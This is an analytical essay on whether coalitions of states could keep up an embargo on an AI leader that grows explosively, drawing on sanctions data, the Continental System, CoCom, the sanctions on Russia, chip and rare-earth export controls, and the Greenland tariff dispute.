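|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the main sender (1 = none, 4 = significant) | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| An international organisation backed the sanctions | 22% | 10% |
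| Another country helped the target | 11% | 25% |
| Average cost to the target, without Iraq in the 1990s | 2.1% of output | 0.7% of output |
| Average length | 6.2 years | 11.7 years |

One would expect these differences, but they rest on very few cases. The 22% represents two successes and the 10% represents two failures. Drury's *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (1998) reanalysed an earlier version of the data and found that most of the relationships behind the study's policy advice were not statistically significant.

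The target's economy was also nearly always far smaller than the sender's. In the median episode, the sender's economy was about 105 times as large. An AI leader with more than half of world output would have a larger economy than all its senders combined, and no episode in the data comes close to that.

### Who enforces the embargo?

Bigger coalitions have not done better overall. Across all goals, Hufbauer and colleagues give successful and failed sanctions the same average score for international cooperation, 2.1 out of 4. Some earlier studies even found that sanctions worked less often when more countries cooperated.

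Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, used Fearon's distinction between bargaining and enforcement to examine why multilateral sanctions fail. Allies might have watered the sanctions down during negotiations, or agreed to firm sanctions and then broken them. His evidence pointed to the second explanation. Coalitions without an international organisation behind them tended to backslide, and a target that expects this has good reason to wait instead of conceding. In a 2014 reply to Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Drezner wrote that coalitions with institutional backing are far more likely to succeed than ad hoc groups.

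Martin also studied 99 sanctions cases since 1945 for a book. According to a short review by Diebold, the book's two central findings are that allies cooperate more when an international institution is involved and when the main sender is willing to bear heavy costs. The second finding makes sense in terms of δ, because allies who see a government hurt its own exporters can be fairly sure that it won't drop the policy next month and leave them to carry on without it.

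The UN Security Council could not provide that backing here, because the United States and China both have a veto, but the European Union might. In the same 2014 exchange, Bryan Early described his study with Robert Spice of 164 sanctions episodes. EU members rarely profited from sanctioned trade when the EU itself had imposed the sanctions, although they were otherwise more likely than other countries to do so. The Arab League's sanctions had a similar effect on its members, while the much larger UN had trouble policing its own. Early thinks small organisations can watch their members more closely and more easily compensate those that lose out.

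Early also searched nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002 for countries that sharply increased their trade with the target after the sanctions began. A single such country made the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year. The United Arab Emirates increased its trade in this way with Iran, and Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Spain did so with Cuba. America's closest military allies were far more likely to do this than other countries.

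Alliances may not hold an embargo together, because an ally can profit from trading with the target while trusting that its protector won't abandon it for doing so. If China were the country growing explosively, the United States would have to watch for embargo-breaking by its allies as well as by Russia.

### The Continental System, 1806 to 1813

Napoleon tried to embargo Britain, the first country to industrialise. After Trafalgar he had no fleet that could carry an invasion there, so in November 1806 he banned trade with Britain throughout his empire. He then extended the ban to nearly all of continental Europe through conquests and treaties. Russia agreed to join at Tilsit in July 1807. Portugal refused, and a French army invaded it that autumn.

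Napoleon's embargo hurt Britain when he enforced it. The historian François Crouzet found serious damage to British exports in two periods, roughly from mid-1807 to mid-1808 and again from 1810 to 1812. Between those periods, Spain rose against the French, British merchants gained new markets in Latin America, and Napoleon had to fight Austria. Crouzet thinks the embargo might have worked if Napoleon had been able to enforce it strictly for longer.

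Napoleon couldn't sustain his embargo on Britain, partly because the people under it wanted British goods. Smugglers supplied them from Heligoland, a North Sea island that Britain had taken from Denmark. Napoleon's brother Louis, whom he had made king of Holland, tolerated much of the smuggling because the Dutch lived by trade. Napoleon annexed Holland in 1810. Meanwhile, he was selling French merchants licences to trade with Britain, and French grain helped to feed the British after a poor harvest. In Martin's account, the country leading an embargo wins its allies' trust by visibly bearing costs, but Napoleon was making money from trade that he forbade to his allies.

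The embargo hurt Russia more than most. Britain had been the main buyer of its timber, hemp, flax and tallow, and French merchants could not replace the British because they bought less and their ships could not get past the British navy. Landowners lost income, customs revenue fell, and the paper rouble lost more than half its value. In December 1810 Tsar Alexander I opened Russian ports to neutral ships, many of which carried British cargoes, and put heavy duties on French luxuries. Russia had kept to the embargo for about three years, a little less than the forty months the outside states needed in the worked example.

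In the repeated game, Alexander's payoff from cooperating (C) was low and his payoff from defecting (T) was high. He decided he could accept the punishment (P), which turned out to include a French invasion in 1812.

Like the country in the AI case, Britain was the world's technological leader and sold things that its neighbours badly wanted. But the differences are large. The coalition's members joined because they feared France, not Britain, and many of them looked for a way out from the beginning. A coalition of states that feared the target itself would have a better reason to stay together. Napoleon was also trying to close Britain's markets, whereas the outside states would mainly try to withhold machines and parts. And the British economy was growing by less than 2% a year, so Britain didn't become much richer or more tempting as a trading partner from one year to the next.

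The embargo also helped the side that imposed it. Réka Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the French regions with the most protection from British competition took up mechanised cotton spinning faster than others and were still ahead decades later. An embargo could help outside states build their own AI industries in the same way. But French spinners could use machines that Britain had already invented, whereas Kokotajlo worries that copied designs would be out of date before anyone could build them.

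### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, lasted much longer. The United States and its European allies set it up in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc, and Japan and others joined later. Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses. CoCom had no treaty and couldn't punish anybody. Each government licensed its own exporters, but it needed the consent of all the others for a sale that the lists prohibited.

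The United States wanted something closer to economic warfare, and during the Korean War it got a fairly broad embargo. But the European members of CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls, had traded with Eastern Europe before the Second World War and wanted to do so again. In 1954 the members cut the list of restricted industrial goods by about half. Britain dropped the extra restrictions on China in 1957, and most other members followed. The remaining controls were narrow enough for each government to accept.

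American aid helped hold the coalition together in the early years. A 1951 law required the president to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but it allowed exceptions, and presidents always made them. The aid and the threat to withdraw it are a fair example of the side payments that Martin describes.

CoCom worked worst when the United States asked its allies for sacrifices it was avoiding itself. Reagan ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981 because it hurt farmers. The next year he tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their firms to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave way within five months. Michael Mastanduno argued in *Economic Containment* (1992) that American leadership of CoCom depended a good deal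 on the example the United States set. In the 1970s it had asked for more exceptions to CoCom's controls than any other member.

Some companies also broke the embargo. In 1987 it came out that the Norwegian firm Kongsberg and a subsidiary of Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress responded by sanctioning Toshiba, which gave other companies a reason to be more careful.

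Whether CoCom succeeded depends on how success is measured. Hufbauer and colleagues mention it as a case where close cooperation did not guarantee success. Because CoCom was a strategic embargo, the right measure is how long it delayed Soviet technology. Soviet computers fell years behind, but central planning probably contributed at least as much as the embargo.

CoCom is the closest precedent for a narrow embargo, because its members withheld advanced machines, including chipmaking equipment, from a rival while ordinary trade continued. It lasted for 44 years because the payoffs favoured cooperation. The Soviet Union was a poor customer with little foreign currency, so a member had little to gain by selling while the others held back (T). The Soviet army was stationed in the middle of Germany, so members feared what would happen if they all sold (P). The United States, which organised the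 embargo, also protected the other members.

If China led, outside states could hope to repeat some of this, although China is a far better customer than the Soviet Union was. The existing export-control coalition against China is a test of that hope. If the United States led, outside states would be in almost the opposite position to CoCom's members. They would have to act against their protector and best customer, and hold back a country ahead of them in technology, whereas CoCom's members only had to keep a rival behind.

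### The sanctions on Russia since 2022

Within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, more than thirty governments had restricted exports to Russia. The G7 and the European Union also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. By the end of 2025, nearly four years later, no important member had left the coalition.

The coalition sanctioning Russia survived partly by making exceptions. When the EU banned most other Russian crude, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic could keep buying oil through a Soviet-era pipeline. The EU also kept importing Russian gas, and agreed only in December 2025 to stop by late 2027. EU sanctions need unanimous renewal every six months, which gives each member a regular chance to ask for concessions. Slovakia held up a new package for weeks in the summer of 2025 over the plans to end gas imports. To avoid the need for unanimous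 renewal, the other governments used a majority vote that December to keep Russia's reserves frozen indefinitely.

The United States and Europe also began to differ over sanctions on Russian oil. In December 2022 they had agreed that Western ships and insurers could handle Russian oil only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The EU and Britain lowered this cap to $47.60 in 2025, but the United States didn't. In October 2025 the United States imposed its own sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies.

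Countries outside the coalition left a bigger gap in the sanctions. India bought about 2% of its crude oil from Russia before the war, and the share rose to more than a third after Russia offered a discount. In August 2025 the United States added a 25% tariff on Indian goods in response. China increased its trade with Russia by well over half in three years. European cars and machines reached Russia through Kyrgyzstan and other neighbours, whose imports jumped without any matching change in their own economies.

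Chips for missiles also reached Russia, mostly through China and Hong Kong, but Russia paid more for them. Researchers at the Bank of Finland estimated that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. The embargo thus acted like a tax on these imports. Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1% in 2022, grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, helped by military spending, and then slowed to about 1% growth in 2025.

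A tax of 87% is a serious burden for a country with 2% of world output, but an AI leader growing at 30% a year could pay it easily. Higher prices also attract sellers, so a richer target would attract more of them. This is probably the most discouraging lesson for a broad embargo. It applies less to EUV machines, because nobody can buy them in small batches through third countries such as Kyrgyzstan.

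In other ways Russia was an easy target. Most coalition members outside Eastern Europe traded little with it except in energy. Its market was not growing much, so T stayed roughly constant. It had also invaded a neighbour, which settled the argument about its intentions, as growth statistics could not have done. If it took an invasion to form the coalition, and India and China still stayed out, a coalition against a peaceful leader would have much weaker grounds.

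### A treaty that starts at 20%

Amadori and his co-authors propose a treaty for middle powers that addresses several of these problems. It has a threshold of 20% of world output and population, and rising penalties, each of which all members would impose at the same time. Outsiders would lose access to members' AI hardware and software, and could not sell AI services to members.

The starting threshold is the best part of the design. Before the treaty takes effect, a state gives up very little by signing. The state whose signature brings the total past 20% also makes a big difference by joining, so its q is large. But a threshold gives some states more bargaining power than others. In a coalition of the European Union, India and Japan, for example, India supplies most of the people, and the other two have only about 7% of the world's population. India could therefore decide whether the treaty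 took effect and could demand a great deal before signing, which is an acute form of Fearon's haggling problem.

Acting together also helps. Hufbauer and colleagues advise senders to impose strong sanctions at once, because a target can adapt to gradual ones, but they acknowledge that a coalition needs time to agree. If members have settled the penalties in advance, they only have to agree that the leader has crossed the line. The leader would certainly dispute that, and some members would accept its arguments if their exports were at stake. Still, the window for an embargo is perhaps twenty months, so saving even a few months would be worthwhile.

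The leader could respond to joint penalties by treating coalition members differently, such as by offering Japan a trade deal while putting tariffs on Germany. Asialink's *Middle power prisoners* describes the American tariffs of 2025 as this kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which middle powers had leverage as a group but faced pressure one by one. It also suggests that collective resistance is harder against Washington than against Beijing. Amadori and his co-authors acknowledge that the first version of their proposal did not address separate pressure on members, and they suggest heavy penalties for leaving the coalition.

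In the repeated game, a penalty lowers T, the payoff from leaving. If T is 21 and the penalty subtracts 12, the required δ drops from 0.9 to 0.75. This makes the embargo easier to sustain, but only if the remaining members carry out the threat. They would have to do so just after losing a member, at a cost to themselves, and perhaps while considering whether to leave too. The leader's offers would also keep growing, whereas the penalty can't grow much faster than the economies of the states that impose it.

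At the starting threshold, the treaty couldn't support a general embargo on an American leader. Members would hold 20% of world output and the United States 25%, and the countries producing the remaining 55% would still be free to trade with it, so members would have to begin with chokepoints. The hope is that membership would then keep growing, because each new member makes it more costly to stay outside. The leader's bloc could grow in the same way, as in the previous section's growth example. Which bloc attracted more members would depend on which had more to offer at the start.

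### MIRI's coalition with both superpowers inside

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods. In MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large AI training runs, bring AI chips into monitored data centres and control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before China caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

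In a follow-up post of November 2025, MIRI argues that an agreement can work even if some countries refuse to join. It notes that, besides the chokepoints at TSMC and ASML, American firms design most AI chips, and Korean and American firms dominate the memory market. If the countries where these firms are based and China all joined, an outsider could not produce modern AI hardware, and the chips it already owned would wear out or become obsolete. Members would share supervised computing power with countries that joined, and would punish holdouts with trade restrictions, sanctions and, if necessary, sabotage.

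Leaving would be difficult too. A member that withdrew would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its AI chip clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. Losing the chips lowers T much more directly than a tariff would, since a country without them has little to gain from breaking the ban.

MIRI acknowledges several pressures that could break up the coalition. Smaller countries would find monitoring expensive. Researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and companies there could undercut members' firms, which would then lobby their governments to stay out. Members with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted that they could stop a project elsewhere.

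The argument for partial membership is persuasive when the outsider is a country like Brazil, but much weaker when it is the leader. If the United States stayed out, it would keep most of the chip designers, the largest stock of AI chips and some advanced factories, including one that TSMC runs in Arizona. Other states could still stop most of its imports of new chips. If a chip lasts five years and the leader bought its stock evenly over that time, it would still have two thirds of its chips twenty months after a complete cut-off, though it would be unable to expand.

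MIRI avoids this difficulty by assuming that the leader wants to be a member. That makes sense if the leader's government believes that superintelligence would kill its own citizens. Collapse of the agreement would then be a catastrophe for everyone, and with the payoff from collapse (P) at −100, cooperation requires a δ of only 0.15 even when the payoff from defecting (T) is 21. A government that expected its AI to make it rich and dominant wouldn't see collapse as a catastrophe. MIRI's agreement therefore depends on the leader sharing the fear of superintelligence, whereas an embargo is meant for a leader that doesn't share it.

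MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals can cooperate, citing old enemies who fought side by side, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Germany. These examples show that hostile states can form a coalition, but not how often they do, because the list includes only coalitions that formed. It omits, for example, the six kingdoms that failed to unite against Qin. Nearly all the states on the list were also facing an army.

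MIRI adds that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A coalition embargoing a growing economy could therefore weaken early. If the embargo halved the leader's growth, voters in the outside states would see the danger shrinking and ask why they were still bearing the embargo's economic cost. The leader would still be ahead, and its market would still be the largest in the world.

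## How have governments used supply leverage over AI powers so far?

Several governments have had to decide whether to withhold supplies from the United States or China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI, but none has yet faced that choice with a country whose economy was growing explosively. The United States and its allies have kept chipmaking machines from China. China has restricted exports of rare earths. European governments could have used access to ASML's machines as leverage in disputes with the United States in 2026, but they didn't. None of these governments thought the other side was about to outgrow the rest of the world, so their choices are better evidence of how they act in ordinary disputes than of how they would act if they feared being outgrown.

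### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the chip controls

The Dutch government licensed ASML to sell EUV machines to China in 2018. American officials began lobbying against the licence that year, and the Dutch let it lapse in June 2019, before ASML had delivered any machines, according to van der Lugt's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* (2024). The Dutch gave up little in this concession to an ally, since ASML had not yet entered the market it lost, and the ban has lasted more than seven years. The Americans still aren't sure that it has held. Casteels reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML in July 2026 that one machine may have reached China, which ASML denied.

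The United States next made a larger request, asking Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. It had restricted its own sales in October 2022, which cost American firms business that Japanese and Dutch firms could take over. After months of American persuasion, Japan required licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment from July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's most advanced immersion machines from September. Neither government named China in its rules.

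Van der Lugt writes that the Americans brought their support for Ukraine into the negotiations, though she gives no source for this. She also complains that the first American rules left out etching tools, where American firms lead, until Dutch companies protested. Four months after the Dutch announced their limits, the United States extended its own rules to some older immersion machines, claiming authority over foreign machines with any American content. In 2024 the Dutch tightened their rules to match and took over the licensing of two of these models, according to ASML disclosures cited in amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion newsletter.

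For several years the controls cost the Dutch less than one might expect, because Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy the machines that were still legal. Most of these were deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type that includes the immersion models. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The controls lasted partly because their cost has only now begun to show, with China's share of revenue down to 19% in the first nine months of 2026.

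Export controls have slowed China's chipmaking without stopping it. SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses its DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei, but only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. Chinese toolmakers have raised their share of the home market from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. If China became the AI leader, outside states would start with the most important machine already withheld, but China would be several years into replacing the others.

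### American chips for a quarter of the proceeds

The United States, which organised these controls, also relaxed its own. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. By August it was allowing them again in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump offered Nvidia similar terms for the much better H200, with the government's share raised to 25%.

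No foreign government forced Trump to go easy on chip controls. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that a ban would hand that market to Huawei. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) credits Huang with persuading Trump and his cabinet almost single-handedly.

Nvidia's H200 sales to China lasted less than a year. In November 2026, new revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore weakened CEO Jensen Huang's position in Washington. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling licensed H200s. Congress is now preparing a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation ahead of the H200.

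American policy therefore changed direction twice in about a year, largely following one company's political fortunes. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch critics of the controls point out that American firms keep getting exemptions while ASML loses sales. Martin's finding that allies follow a sender that visibly bears costs suggests that the Nvidia deals made the coalition a little harder to hold together. A China growing by 30% a year could also buy far more chips at far higher prices, and an American government would find a quarter of that money harder to turn down.

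### The MATCH Act

The next attempt to tighten the controls is the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), which members of both parties introduced in Congress on 2 April 2026. It would stop sales of immersion machines to anyone in China and cut off servicing and spare parts for the factories of five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

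The Senate version would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, with an extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Commerce Department would then have to control the foreign machines itself under the foreign direct product rule if an ally still hadn't complied, diplomatic options had been exhausted, and further delay would harm American security.

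ASML earned 29% of its revenue in China in 2025 and expects about 20% this year. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion a year in Chinese sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That would be nearly €5 billion on last year's sales. Estimates usually put ASML's servicing revenue in China at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so his figure probably includes lost sales of new machines to Chinese customers.

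Servicing also matters more than new sales for slowing China down. The Chinese memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months, IO+ reports. In the earlier worked example, the outside states had 20 months to start an embargo, minus the time the leader's stockpiles lasted. By that arithmetic, a ban on new machines would come too late whenever it started, but a ban on servicing would leave them two to eight months to start.

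Cutting off servicing could be harder than it looks. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects that a Chinese firm would respond by hiring ASML's local staff and taking the machines apart to learn from them.

The Dutch government has fought the bill openly. It told Washington that the extraterritorial rules were unacceptable, and Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that he aimed to keep the bill from passing. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely unwise and planned to raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Other Europeans have joined in. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper drawing partly on Reuters and Bloomberg reports, quoted the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". It also quoted the French trade minister, Nicolas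 Forissier, who said that all the EU's instruments remained available but that France would not react impulsively.

So far the objections have had little effect. Eastland reported on 4 December that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to put the bill into the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package. Negotiators had replaced a ban on ASML servicing restricted machines with a requirement to get American permission. This may not help ASML much, because an earlier Senate text described by Zhang also required licences, with a policy of refusing them.

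Reiners expects that even if the bill becomes law, the White House will have discretion over how strictly to apply it. He argues that the Dutch, who gave way in 2019 and 2023, are resisting now because European governments do not share the American interest in holding back Chinese AI and benefit from Chinese competition with the closed American models. European governments have become much tougher on China in 2026, but over factory overcapacity and dependence on Chinese supplies.

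This tests what allies will give up when they don't feel threatened. A government that feared being outgrown by China might be more willing to give up a fifth of ASML's sales. The dispute is also less about the machines themselves than it appears, because the Netherlands already licenses some of them and says it prefers to decide case by case. A frightened Dutch government could make those decisions stricter without a new law.

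### China's rare-earth licences

China has used its control of rare earths faster than the United States has used its allies' chokepoints, and it got more in return. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including two that makers of high-performance magnets need. The licences came slowly, and in May Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets.

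In October China announced wider controls, covering five more elements and, for the first time, goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The rule on foreign-made goods imitated American rules for chips. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, and China suspended the October controls before most had taken effect. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended for a year a new rule extending its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies.

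The truce left part of the system in place. The dates below come from The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

| Chinese measure | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
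| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign goods containing Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China extended both suspensions in November 2026 for only two months each. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had paused restrictions aimed at the United States without dismantling its export-control regime. The ban on sales to American military users also remains.

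This arrangement costs China very little, because rare earths are a tiny part of its exports and it usually only has to threaten. But it loses some leverage each time, because buyers look for other suppliers and keep them afterwards. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner. Finding new suppliers is slow, though. American firms hit by the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 took three years on average to find one elsewhere in Asia, according to research described in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief*. That average covers all kinds of goods, many of them easier to replace than refined rare earths.

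Three years is longer than the 20-month window in the worked example, so if the United States were the leader and hadn't already prepared, China could do damage within that window. American AI and robots might shorten the three years a good deal, and the warnings of 2025 have given the United States a head start.

China has shown that it is willing to withhold an important input from the United States, but not that it would do so for long. It wanted lower tariffs and looser chip controls, so it had good reason to stop once it won some concessions, and it has never had to sustain a full cut-off for years. The licences also hit European firms that had no part in the dispute. If the United States led in AI, an embargo on it would need those firms' governments to join or at least not interfere, and this treatment makes them less likely to cooperate.

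### Greenland and the Anti-Coercion Instrument

On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a 10% tariff on Denmark and seven other countries that had sent troops to Greenland. The tariff would rise to 25% in June and last until Denmark sold the island to the United States. This demand frightened European governments more than any tariff had. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) notes that six of the eight countries were EU members.

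The EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament held up a trade deal with the United States, according to *How Europeans closed ranks to defend Greenland against Trump* (Liboreiro, 2026). France also called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument for the first time. On 21 January, after meeting NATO's secretary general in Davos, Trump dropped his tariff threat and cited the framework of a future deal. EU leaders met the next day without taking a decision, then went back to implementing the trade deal.

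The Anti-Coercion Instrument is an EU regulation in force since December 2023. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, when China was restricting trade with Lithuania over its ties with Taiwan. It lets the EU respond to economic pressure from another country by shutting that country's firms out of public contracts, limiting investment, and restricting imports and exports. In principle, the export restrictions could cover ASML's machines.

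The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is slow to use. IBTimes UK's *Macron Pushes EU to Deploy Trade 'Bazooka' Against Trump* reports that the Commission can take up to four months to examine whether there has been coercion, and that member states then have to agree by qualified majority. The Independent's *Macron urges EU to consider trade 'bazooka'* (2026) estimates that the whole procedure would take at least six months.

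The harder part is winning a qualified majority, which takes 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Global Trade Policy Observatory, a think tank, collected 27 cases since 2016 in which another country put economic pressure on EU members. In its *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, Lukas Schaupp reports that even the broadest case directly affected only seven members, and that 12 had never been a target. States that weren't targeted can still vote out of solidarity, but they would risk retaliation over another country's problem. Schaupp wants the Commission to decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control of the response. In a companion article, *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue that the legal tool is good enough and that the obstacle is political will.

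Nobody knows how a vote to use the instrument over Greenland would have gone, and accounts of Germany's position differ. *EU to stay 'cordial' with US after Trump's Greenland threats* (Parrock, 2026) describes Germany as hesitant, while a diplomat quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *As Trump ramps up 'coercive' push for Greenland* counted it among the supporters.

People also disagree about why Trump backed down. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen credited European firmness and unity, but admitted other things may have played a part. American share prices had fallen, and midterm elections were coming. Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from Trump's Greenland tariff threats?* (2026) praises European governments for speaking mildly in public while clearly signalling that they would retaliate. Rosa Balfour of Carnegie Europe was less flattering. She told Reuters that Europe had "far more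 leverage than it has dared to use", as The Express Tribune reported.

The measures under consideration were conventional. The tariff package taxed American goods but did not restrict European exports, including ASML's machines. Taxing bourbon is a much smaller step than cutting off TSMC's supply of machines, and would provoke a milder US response. Governments that hope to settle a dispute within a week have little reason to start with the measure that would be hardest to reverse.

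### Europe and the June cut-off

Five months later the United States ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its best models. No European government is known to have threatened to withhold ASML's machines in response. EU leaders met the following week and asked the Commission for new trade weapons, but these were meant to deal with Chinese exports (Bermingham 2026, *EU leaders ask Brussels to come up with new trade weapons*). Washington lifted the restrictions after negotiating with Anthropic, so Europe didn't have to decide whether to tolerate a longer ban.

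The Anti-Coercion Instrument might not have applied anyway. The regulation defines coercion as using trade or investment measures to press the EU or a member state into a particular policy choice, but the American order covered every foreign national and demanded nothing from Europe. An explosively growing leader could easily outgrow other countries without demanding anything from them either. The EU would then have no coercion to respond to and would need another legal basis for an embargo, most likely the export controls that each member state runs for itself.

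Two years before the cut-off, Van der Lugt argued for using ASML as leverage, saying the EU could trade access to the company's machines for the chip technology it lacks. She argues that when the United States overrode the Dutch limits in October 2023, the issue changed from security, which member states handle, to trade, which the EU handles. The EU should therefore, she says, have considered the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Instead, she writes, the largest member states treated ASML as something to bargain with on behalf of their car industries.

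Casteels thinks this overrates what Europe can do. Less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, so Europe has almost no chip industry that could buy the machines it refused to sell to others. The Netherlands has restrained ASML only when the United States wanted it to. Casteels adds that the Dutch would find it much harder to replace American markets and parts than the United States would find it to do without Dutch consent. These objections are stronger than the legal argument, but they concern a long trade dispute, and a short refusal in an emergency wouldn't require Europe to buy the machines itself.

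### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031*, a scenario by a group of investors, AI researchers and people from security think tanks, describes how this could end. It circulated widely among European officials in 2026. In it, the United States makes the Dutch stop selling older DUV machines to China in 2028. Other EU member states offer little support, and the Dutch get nothing in return. The next year, the United States rations access to its best AI by country and puts most of Europe in the second tier. The EU tries to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, nicknamed the "trade bazooka", but the vote falls short of a qualified majority.

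In the paper's scenario, Europe is drifting towards China by 2031, and the White House issues an ultimatum to take control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China or be left isolated. The paper recommends building far more computing capacity in Europe with American partners. It also recommends that a small coalition of countries that matter to the AI supply chain, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada, use its joint leverage to secure access to the best models.

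In a long Substack critique of the scenario, Frederike shares its frustration with European policy but thinks it depends on too many unproven assumptions. It assumes that the best models keep a large and lasting lead, and that countries without them suffer badly. Other developers currently catch up in three to four months on average, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The scenario also assumes that the United States and China ban open models, which anyone can download, and this removes Europe's obvious alternative. She objects that the scenario details the consequences of ignoring the danger but not those of preparing for a danger that never arrives.

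She also criticises the paper's proposal that Europe invest in data centres in return for security guarantees from Washington. In the paper's own scenario, Washington rations AI as soon as supply runs short. She writes that a promise does not count as a guarantee if Washington keeps it only while doing so requires no sacrifice. The proposed coalition members would also compete with one another for the same scarce chips.

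Oddly, the story also treats ASML mainly as something for the Americans to take. Both superpowers need the company, and Europe could use it to bargain for most of the five years. The story assumes Europe lacks the political will to do so. That may be right, since Europe hasn't done so yet, but a seizure would be an unprecedented act against an ally.

The MATCH Act allows a partial check on the scenario. American pressure over DUV machines arrived two years earlier than in the scenario, and the Dutch have had more support. France and the Commission have backed them publicly, and President Macron said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. Neither France nor the Commission has yet had to sacrifice anything to support the Dutch. If the bill passes, governments will have to choose between retaliating and letting the Dutch give way.

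### How quickly could governments act?

In the worked example, the outside states had 20 months at best to start an embargo, and about 7 or 8 under less generous assumptions. The table shows how long real measures have taken or would take.

| Measure | Time to take effect |
|---|---|
| American order cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 | Hours |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | 2 days after the American tariff announcement |
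| EU Anti-Coercion Instrument | At least 6 months (never used) |
| Japanese controls on chipmaking tools | 9 months after the American rules |
| Dutch controls on immersion machines | Almost 11 months after the American rules |
| MATCH Act controls on allies' machines | Almost 17 months after the bill's introduction, if it becomes law at the end of December 2026 and allies get the full 240 days |

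A government can act almost immediately once it decides to. Persuading allies to join took most of a year in 2023, even though the United States led the effort and had in reserve a rule it could have used to compel them. If the United States were the country leading in AI, the other states would have no comparable organiser. If they took as long as the allies did in 2023, an embargo would begin in time only under the more generous assumptions.

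Fear can shorten this to a few weeks, as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Greenland dispute is also a useful comparison with the 2025 tariff dispute, because it involved nearly the same governments and the same American president. In 2025 France and Spain wanted to retaliate while Germany and Italy wanted a compromise, and the EU accepted many of Trump's terms. In January 2026, with an ally's territory at stake instead of trade, diplomats in Brussels spoke of a shared determination to endure economic pain and had a retaliation list ready within days.

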